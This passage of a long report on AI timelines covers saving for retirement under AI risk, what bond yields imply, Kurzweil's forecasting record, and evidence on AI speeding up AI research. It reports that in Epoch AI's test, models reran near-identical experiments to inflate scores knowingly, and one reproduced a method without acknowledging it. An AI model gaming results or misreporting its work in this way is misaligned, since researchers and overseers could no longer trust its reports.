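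The model gives a usual saving rate of half of income only because it makes retirement as long as work. With 40 years of work and 20 of retirement, the usual rate is a third, and a 50 percent chance that savings become useless lowers it to a fifth, or 60 percent of the usual amount. The shorter the retirement compared with the career, the closer the answer comes to the forum rule, so the rule is a decent approximation for people who plan to retire late. Adding interest to this version of the model doesn't change the saving rate. Each saved dollar grows, but the worker also needs fewer of them, and with logarithmic satisfaction these effects cancel. Attitudes to risk matter more. With a risk aversion of 2 (the logarithm corresponds to 1), a 50 percent chance that savings become useless cuts saving only to 83 percent of the usual amount in the original model, where work and retirement are equally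 long.

In this model nobody should ever save nothing unless p is 100 percent, because the logarithm makes retiring with no money infinitely bad. Real retirees usually have something else to live on. If a state pension will pay a fraction g of the worker's wage, the best saving rate becomes

s = (1 − p − g)/(2 − p)

and it reaches zero when g equals 1 − p. Soares's risk of 50 percent per decade amounts to 75 percent over 20 years. Somebody who believed that, was 20 years from retirement and could count on a pension worth a quarter of their wage would have no reason to save. His decision is therefore defensible on his own estimate. For somebody who thinks the risk is 15 percent, the pension would have to replace 85 percent of the wage.

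The forum post makes an exception for people who expect AI to take their jobs soon, and for them the danger can matter more than everything above. Consider a worker in mid-career who expects the same wage in the next stretch of working life as in this one, and who would otherwise have no reason to put money aside for it. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance of losing all later wages. The worker maximizes

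ln(1 − s) + 0.8 ln(1 + s) + 0.2 ln(s)

which leads to the equation 2s² + 0.2s − 0.2 = 0 and a saving rate of about 27 percent. Even a 5 percent chance of losing everything calls for saving about 15 percent. Unemployment pay would lower both figures.

If the worker faces both dangers at once, with a 40 percent chance that savings prove useless, a 40 percent chance that wages continue and a 20 percent chance that wages vanish, the best saving rate drops only from 27 percent to 21 percent. The drop is small because nearly all the saving was for the case where wages vanish, which is as likely as before. Adam Gleave, who takes the risk of extinction seriously and still saves more than he used to, seems to be reasoning this way.

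*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) treats shares in AI companies as insurance against the displacement of workers. As an experiment, Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board wrote only the preface and had AI agents write the rest. In the paper's main example, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household 25 percent worse off. Dividends from AI companies more than triple at the same time, while those from other companies rise by only a fifth, so AI shares pay best when the household most needs the money.

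The insurance is limited because ordinary savers can't buy the large share of equity that founders and early investors hold privately, and no share pays out after extinction. It is also expensive. In Chen's model, a 1 percent chance of a singularity in each period makes AI shares roughly twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. A commenter on the forum post thought that the stock market hadn't yet priced in the early arrival of human-level AI, and expected thousandfold returns. Other economists have looked for an answer in the price of government debt.

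### What interest rates suggest investors expect

Chow and colleagues argue that bonds are a clearer signal of investors' expectations than shares. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save for that time. In both cases borrowers must offer more to attract lenders, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should rise. Share prices are harder to interpret, because growth might raise them while the prospect of extinction would lower them.

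The simplest version of this reasoning is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. A yearly risk of death adds directly to r. The paper defines transformative AI as technology that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. If γ is 1, raising g from 2 percent to 30 percent would raise r by 28 percentage points.

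Chow, Halperin and Mazlish checked the link between growth and real interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, which sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, higher real rates have tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Survey data on expected inflation in 89 countries gave similar results. The economists had first made the argument in a forum post, where they observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

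Rates have since risen. The 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent on May 10, 2023, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Halperin said on a Mercatus Center podcast, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), that it was 2.75 percent by the end of March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still considered this far too low if markets expected 30 percent growth in the next 10 or perhaps 20 years. He also admitted that interest rates could hardly show whether investors expected growth of 5 percent rather than 2 or 3.

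A rough calculation shows which expectations about AI are consistent with those rates. Suppose there is a chance p that within 30 years repayment will be worth almost nothing to a lender, because the lender is dead or extremely rich. To compensate, the lender needs a yearly rate higher by about −ln(1 − p)/30. A 10 percent chance adds 0.35 of a percentage point, and a 50 percent chance adds 2.3 points. Soares's risk of 50 percent per decade would add almost 7. If AI explained the whole rise from 1.6 to 2.75 percent, p would be about 29 percent, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two figures come from different sources. Still, on the theory that Chow and colleagues use, bond prices are hard to reconcile with most investors agreeing with Soares or Musk, but they are easily consistent with a chance of one in ten, or even one in four.

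Rates kept climbing over the summer. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that inflation-adjusted borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade, as both AI companies and governments sold more bonds. The yield on 30-year US government bonds, not adjusted for inflation, later hit 5.69 percent, a 24-year high, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. The Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, and about 70 percent of that fifth, or roughly a seventh of the whole rise, to hopes of faster growth. Most of the rest of AI's share comes from borrowing by technology companies, which had issued nearly $280 billion of debt by early September. Lenders can charge more because of that borrowing without expecting anything unusual in 2050.

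Investors' reactions to AI news are harder to reconcile with the theory. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. This happened mostly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, this would mean that impressive new AI makes investors expect slightly slower growth, or makes them think extinction or unlimited plenty slightly less likely, and both explanations are hard to believe.

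Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, asked whether AI news explains the rise in the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Estimates of this rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Across the three-day windows around AI releases, however, each of four estimates fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 of a point. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the rise, and news from Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it. They call the increase a puzzle and acknowledge that their sample is short and that they may have misclassified some events.

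Fast growth may not raise interest rates if some people don't share in it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2 percent to 11 percent a year, yet the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. The households in his model differ, and Andrews and Farboodi explain how that can push rates down. If AI enriches people who own risky assets, the households that buy safe bonds may expect to have less, and so save more. They add that rates could also fall if rich people save much of their gains in safe assets, or if AI improves the government's finances and so makes its bonds safer.

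Maresca (2025) had earlier found an effect in the opposite direction in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, workers lose their incomes to machines, and people's wealth at that moment determines how much of the machines' labor they control. This gives everyone a reason to build up wealth beforehand, but interest rates still rise substantially before the technology arrives.

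Another objection is that growth brings better goods as well as more of them, as Nicholas Decker points out in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). If a dollar in 2050 can buy something far better than anything on sale now, people may want to save their dollars, and falling interest rates could be a sign that powerful AI is arriving. This would also undercut the saving model above, which assumes that abundance makes savings useless.

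The companies building AI seem to expect a boom. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and forecasters expect them to spend about twice that in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) says that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. But a company can bet its future on a boom even if most bondholders consider one unlikely.

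A saver could still estimate p from the bond market, but would first have to choose among these theories. As long as economists disagree about whether AI should push interest rates up or down, rates are weak evidence of whether transformative AI is near or far off. Keynes would have expected little more from market prices, since he counted trust in them among the habits people use to cover up what they don't know.

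### Where the methods fail

Planning across many futures works only if the list of futures is good. The regret table above omits a future in which medicine lets people live to 150, so that savings have to last for 80 years, which would strengthen the case for saving. It also omits one in which a government confiscates retirement accounts, which could destroy that case. If saving scored 0 in some future and not saving scored 10, the largest regret from saving would jump to 10, and not saving would win. A planner can leave such a future out as too implausible, but that judgment is itself a loose forecast.

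Lempert and colleagues build many scenarios in the hope that one will resemble what happens closely enough for the plan to work. They also asked their panel for surprises, because models tend to contain only what the modelers have thought of. Their hope is reasonable for the next ten or twenty years. It is much weaker for a world run by minds that people can't understand, if Vinge was right about such minds, because nobody can write a scenario for a future they can't conceive of.

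Another problem is that the result depends on the scores chosen. In the table, saving loses one point under shared abundance, but someone who gives up travel and time with young children to save might put the loss at 3. If the alternative is slow change, not saving is then justified when abundance is at least 5/8 likely, or about 63 percent, compared with 83 percent before.

Comparing plans by their largest regret also has a flaw, because adding an option nobody would choose can change the ranking of the others. Suppose somebody adds the option of borrowing heavily to bet on owning a piece of the new order, and scores it −2 under slow change, −2 with lost jobs and 18 under abundance. The best score under abundance is now 18 instead of 10, so the largest regret becomes 9 for saving, 8 for not saving and 10 for the bet. Not saving is now the best choice by this measure, although the scores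 for saving and not saving haven't changed. This is a reason to use the table to find where a plan fails, as the RAND team does with its maps, and not to choose a plan just because its largest regret is the smallest.

For some plans, nobody can fill in the table. In the serious kind of cluelessness Greaves describes, people don't know whether a plan should score higher or lower than doing nothing. Running a million scenarios would show how the answer depends on the assumptions, but not which assumptions are right.

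People need time to revise an adaptive plan. The strategy that survived in the RAND study depended on officials adjusting policy once a year. At the pace that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible, a year would bring as much change as ten years do now, so officials who waited for the annual review would be responding to conditions that had already changed. They would have to agree beforehand which events should trigger which responses, as engineers do when they design a reactor to shut down automatically.

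## Whether technological change is accelerating as Kurzweil says

A planner who reviews a plan once a year can keep up if change continues at its present pace, but not if it accelerates as Kurzweil says. He estimates that the rate of change doubles every ten years, so the world should now be changing about six times as fast as in 2000. US output per hour of work has not accelerated this way. It grew about 3 percent a year around 2000, and in November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported growth of 2.1 percent over the past year. That same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Skeptics and believers mostly disagree about which of these measures is the better guide to 2045.

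### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's evidence that goes back furthest is his chart of milestones from the origin of life to the Web, which he based partly on data collected by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis. In 2002 Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to thirteen lists of turning points. He judged that the S-curve fitted better, and concluded that change was already at its fastest and would slow.

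The data don't clearly show whether technological change follows an exponential or an S-curve. Even at its midpoint, an S-curve is only a factor of two below the exponential that matches its early stretch, and lists of milestones are much too rough to show a difference that small.

The choice of milestones is also a problem for both men, because people tend to remember recent events in more detail than remote ones. Kurzweil's defense was that fifteen lists, from sources as different as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan, all gave the same trend. But the people who made those lists were all looking back from the same era. Someone drawing the chart in 1500 would probably also have found events crowding together toward 1500. The chart is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, and equally weak evidence that it has peaked.

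Projections of this kind have failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That day has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the forecast to show that we can't infer how long growth will last from how well a curve fits past growth.

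### Ideas that get harder to find

*The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves, disputes Kurzweil's dates. Their main objection, which they called the "complexity brake", was that progress slows as scientists learn more about a natural system, because each further advance requires more specialized knowledge. Allen and Greaves accepted that hardware would keep improving, but thought that nobody could write software as capable as a person without first understanding human thought scientifically. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

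Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as complicated as his critics feared, because the genome that specifies it is short. The genome's three billion pairs of DNA letters hold about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million. He assigned half of those to the brain, which he equated to roughly a million lines of code, and argued that the brain builds its complexity by repeating simple patterns. His calculation limits the length of the genetic instructions, but it doesn't show how long people will need to understand the brain they produce.

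Engineers then used neural networks to build capable systems without a theory of human thought. Allen and Greaves were wrong that capable software requires such a theory, though their "complexity brake" may still slow neuroscience itself. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Aaronson thinks the singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed".

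The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured a similar obstacle to acceleration in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by comparing the growth that research produces with the effort that goes into it. Keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. Thorstad compares research to fishing without replacement, because the easiest fish are caught first. He adds that each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

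Kurzweil's model leaves this out, but the chip figures also support the best reply to the objection. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Research effort rose 18-fold over that period, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. If machines did all the research, and each doubling also doubled the amount they could do, each doubling would take 1.14/2, or 57 percent, as long as the one before. If the first took two years, infinitely many doublings would take less than five years in total.

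Nothing like that will happen to chips, because making them also takes mines, power stations and factories. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is stronger here than his point about fishing. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets only ten times faster. He sees a similar limit in physics, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. A defender of Kurzweil who commented on Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005) answered this kind of argument by citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could in principle do about 10^50 calculations a second. Physics therefore leaves plenty of room for faster computers, but that doesn't guarantee that anybody will find the next way to use it in time.

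### A ruler for intelligence

Thorstad also questions whether the curves measure growth in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling.

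A linear gain isn't necessarily small, though. Under the chess rating formula, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so if a rating rises by the same amount each year, the odds grow exponentially. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the measure, and there is no agreed measure of general intelligence. That weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also means that counting calculations can't show that intelligence grows exponentially.

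The philosopher David Chalmers argued that smarter designers always build proportionately smarter machines. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more gifted than an average person but helped to produce the computer. Thorstad answers that we can't infer what happens after many rounds of self-improvement from a single case in the first days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, but he thinks that such an extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence and that its defenders haven't supplied it.

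### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil's claim about hardware is easier to check. His 2001 formula gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations a second per $1,000 for 2025. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for video games, at $1,999. It does about 105 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. That is about 5 × 10^13 per $1,000, roughly a thousandth of the formula's figure for that year. The formula gives that lower figure for late 2015, about nine years before the card's launch.

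The gap shrinks if we count easier arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chip for data centers does about 10^16 operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen different values. Nvidia's chief executive put the price at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024, which gives about 3 × 10^14 operations a second per $1,000, still more than a hundred times too few. Counting 4-bit operations is also generous to Kurzweil, since the mechanical calculators at the start of his curve added numbers with many digits. His own 2024 chart shows a smaller shortfall because it compares growth since 2005, not the level reached.

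The trend also looks slower than the one Kurzweil projected. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Under Kurzweil's 2001 formula, it should now be doubling in less than a year.

The results AI developers get from a dollar of computing have improved much faster than the amount of computing a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. AI companies have also spent more on computing. Together, better methods and higher spending have let AI advance quickly even though hardware has improved more slowly than Kurzweil predicted.

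### Longer and longer tasks

METR's testers time how long skilled humans take to do a set of mostly software tasks, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results. The last column comes from comparing each row with the one above.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
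|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

According to METR (2026), the doubling time averaged about seven months from 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold growth a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns predicts that doubling times will shrink, and these figures are the best current evidence for it.

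The numbers are rough, however. METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, when its staff had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR has since added harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours. It acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than real paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its employees considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

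The technologist Ramez Naam thinks this makes the famous chart badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares the chart with data on how AI performs inside the companies that make it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If AI succeeds about half the time on tasks of around three hours instead of 27, messy work shortens the tasks it can handle roughly ninefold.

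But OpenAI's numbers also show fast growth. In March, its agents completed only 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35 percent of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth at an 80 percent success rate, which matters more to a manager who wants to stop checking the work. The skeptics are right about how capable the agents are, and right to distrust forecasts that AI will do years of work unaided by next year, but they haven't shown that the growth isn't real.

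### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion depends on whether AI improves AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic trying to find out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers attributed most of the speedup to AI and were confident that faster growth in the company's use of computing hadn't caused it.

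This is the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for, but it covers only one year at one company and is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One skeptic complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

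Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, and progress was only 1.9 times as fast, then by the bottleneck arithmetic nearly half of the original research process hadn't sped up at all. The comparison is loose, because the estimate of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews about a recent model, while 1.9 describes a whole year. Still, METR reported seeing no significant bottleneck that would block further progress, so either the employees overrate the help they get or METR missed a bottleneck.

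Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The outcome depends on how much progress each doubling of research speed takes. If that amount stays constant, each doubling arrives in half the time of the last and growth is explosive, but if the amount itself doubles each time, every doubling takes equally long and growth is only exponential. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* recounts that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of this feedback and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at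 four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years.

Epoch AI ran a more direct test and found that AI can't yet do this research alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Human researchers had recently invented a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI took two models that had never seen the technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

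Sol got 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and Owen and Bye cut the figure to 15 percent to account for this. Even that smaller gain seemed to come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 got no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, although their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Two newer models already knew about the human method and still couldn't fully match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it.

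Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues report a similar result in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but quickly dropped them based on poor data, and they stopped with more than half of their budget for AI calls unspent.

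These failures are consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic, where people still direct the research and AI assists them. But as long as people have to choose the questions and check the results, their speed limits the feedback. Owen and Bye also say progress has been exceptionally fast and models would have scored far worse a year earlier, so their finding may not hold for long.

### Why the economy has barely noticed

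Technological change outside computing has been undramatic in recent decades. Quiggin, who reviewed *The Singularity Is Near*, waited six weeks for his copy to reach Australia, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to come by steamship. deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, makes the same case with infant mortality. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, about 20 in 1970 and a little under 6 now. He concludes that most of the improvement came before the digital age.

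Kurzweil is right in absolute terms, but he measures everything proportionally. On that basis, infant mortality has fallen by about 2.3 percent a year both before and since 1970, so the decline did not speed up in the digital age. This counts against his 2001 claim that the rate of progress in all technology doubles every ten years. It counts much less against his current, narrower claim about information technologies.

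Quiggin explains the gap by the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. If computing gets 1 percent cheaper and people buy 1 percent more of it, the elasticity is 1 and total spending stays the same. If the price halves ten times, spending on computing grows fourfold with an elasticity of 1.2 and shrinks to a quarter with an elasticity of 0.8. In the first case, computing takes up more and more of the economy, and economic growth speeds up toward the pace of computing. In the second, computing becomes almost free and almost irrelevant to growth, which slows to the pace of the rest of the economy. Growth stays where it has been only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the figure was slightly above 1.

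Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, applies the argument to the AI boom. He now finds it a bit more plausible that AI will transform fields like coding and mathematics and leave others largely alone, in which case investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centers, though he adds that nobody can tell for sure. Some users certainly want more AI. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62 percent more than in September, though these researchers work for a company that sells AI.

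Bottlenecks hold back the economy as they hold back research. If machines took over a tenth of all paid work, instantly and for free, people could spend the freed time on the other nine-tenths, and output would rise by 11 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds about 1 percentage point to annual growth, which is large by ordinary standards but far short of a singularity. Companies also take time to hand over work, partly because they doubt the results, as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues. The inflated write-ups in Epoch AI's test suggest that they have reason to.

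The delay between a new technology's spread and its measured economic effects has misled skeptics before. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that people could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". From the mid-1990s, growth in American output per hour roughly doubled for about a decade, to nearly 3 percent a year, and then fell back. Computers did eventually raise productivity growth, but the increase was temporary rather than a continuing acceleration.

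In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, tests for signs of a takeoff in growth. In his model, growth explodes only if computing can readily substitute for labor and other inputs. Before a takeoff, output per hour should grow at an increasing rate, and a rising share of income should go to the owners of capital. Nordhaus found that the American economy passed two of seven tests, and even those two implied a takeoff about a century away. The tests are still good, but his data predate current AI systems, so the results may be out of date.

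American output per hour hasn't grown much faster than 3 percent a year over any decade since the Second World War. Growth of 5 percent for several years running would therefore be a clear sign that acceleration had reached the economy. Quiggin gives communications as an example of what to look for in particular industries. Technical progress there ran at 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, then jumped to about 70 percent around 1990, once engineers could send messages in digital form. A similar jump in construction, transport or medical care would be hard to explain without something like Kurzweil's acceleration.

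Economic statistics arrive late, though, and government agencies revise them. A planner who wants an earlier signal can watch AI research. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat its test. If a model invented a method as good as the human one without having seen it, and reported its work honestly, it would have done the part of the work that people still have to do.

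## How well long-range forecasts have done

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, written in the mid to late 1990s, Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The predictions for 2009 and 2019 can now be checked.

Kurzweil (2010) graded the first batch of his predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of his 147 predictions for 2009, he marked 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups add up to 86 percent, the figure his admirers usually quote.

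Kurzweil's category "essentially correct" covers predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two. He defends it with a scene from his film in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He would lose a bet he has made on the date, but he argues that his picture of the future would still have been closer than that of his critics, who had said a computer would take centuries to pass or never would. That is a fair answer to the critics, but a weaker one by his own standard, because he began forecasting in order to time his products.

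### What other graders found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, didn't trust the scores he found online for Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, so he recruited volunteers to grade them again. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) split the predictions into 172 statements. Nine volunteers graded statements in random order, making 531 judgments on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, who could choose which statements to grade, gave harsher grades.

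In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. The volunteers judged 52 percent of the predictions plainly false and 12 percent plainly true, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* The table counts Kurzweil's "essentially correct" and the volunteers' "weakly true" as right, and "weakly false" as wrong.

| Target year and grader | Statements | Right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong |
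|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009, nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| 2009, second group | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The volunteers and Kurzweil graded his 2009 predictions differently mainly because they read them differently. Armstrong told the volunteers to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood and whether that reader could have profited from it, and to give no benefit of the doubt for ambiguous wording. Kurzweil reads each sentence knowing what he meant, and looks for some development that fits it. Lateness doesn't explain the gap, because the volunteers gave the predictions until 2011 to come true, about as much extra time as Kurzweil allowed himself.

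Kurzweil marks his 1999 prediction that "most portable computers do not have keyboards" as correct because cameras, music players and phones contain computers, and most of them had no keyboard in 2009. But laptops still had keyboards, so the prediction would have misled someone who sold shares in a keyboard maker because of it. He also marks it correct that personal computers are commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry, partly because people carry phones in their shirt pockets. He calls it essentially correct that people typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counts the printer on the desk and adds that the separate cores of a processor will soon push the total past twelve.

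IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticizes Kurzweil's forecast, which he repeated on stage in 2005, that computers would disappear by 2010. If "disappear" only means that people carry small devices that do a computer's work, this had already happened by 2005, and many people in the audience were carrying such devices.

Other predictions were clearly wrong. Kurzweil wrote of touchable virtual reality in 2019 that "the all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing," and every volunteer who graded this prediction called it false. His best nontrivial correct prediction for that year was that people would try to protect their privacy with almost unbreakable encryption, but that privacy would remain a major political issue because some database would record practically every move they made. That was a good prediction in 1999, when many people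 expected the Internet to make them anonymous.

The volunteers' scores have faults too. Armstrong told them not to mark predictions down for being trivial, so the highest mark for 2019 went to the forecast that an underclass would still exist. Scoring parts of a sentence separately also affects the totals. Kurzweil predicted that drivers would use "intelligent roads" for long trips and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so the failed forecast still earned half marks. Luck can also change a score. Kurzweil's prediction that most meetings would take place remotely was false in 2019 but true for part of 2020 because of the pandemic.

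Kurzweil made an easily checked forecast that the best supercomputer of 2009 would do 20 quadrillion operations a second. When he graded his own forecasts, the fastest machine was nearly eight times slower than that, and IBM was building one that would reach the target in 2012. He was far off on speed, but a factor of eight is three doublings, so at one doubling a year he was only three years late.

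Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. Armstrong thought most people's 1999 predictions for 2019 would have been much worse than Kurzweil's, which is probably true, but nobody collected any to compare.

### When human-level AI was supposed to arrive

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did about half as well as those for 2009. Some readers wondered whether he was right about what would happen but too early. The human-level AI he predicted for 2029 would arrive in 2039 if everything comes ten years late, or in 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he thought.

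AI itself doesn't seem to be that late. In 2020, a commenter on Armstrong's post wrote that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had only just become good enough for everyday use, and the commenter doubted that anyone extrapolating from the software of 1999 would have expected them.

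In the bet mentioned above, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 in 2002 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. They negotiated elaborate rules for the test, and the money will go to a foundation of the winner's choice.

The deadline for Vinge's forecast is almost the same. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He was right about 2005, but that was easy to get right because few experts expected it within twelve years. 2030 is four years away. AI systems already beat people at many kinds of intellectual work, but in Epoch AI's test this October the best of them still couldn't complete on their own a piece of research that people had done. By Vinge's standard, it hasn't happened yet, but it would no longer be strange if it happened by 2030.

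Other people's dates vary widely. In January 2026 Musk expected AI to surpass all humans combined by 2030. In October Quiggin put superhuman AI 20 years off, around 2046. Cotra's naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year if the speedup she sees in AI research compounds. The combined forecast of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in late 2023 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, that date was 2060.

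The forecast date moved 13 years in one year, so it isn't much of a guide, though it has mostly moved toward Kurzweil's. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put general AI about 50 years away in 2020 and less than ten years away by 2025.

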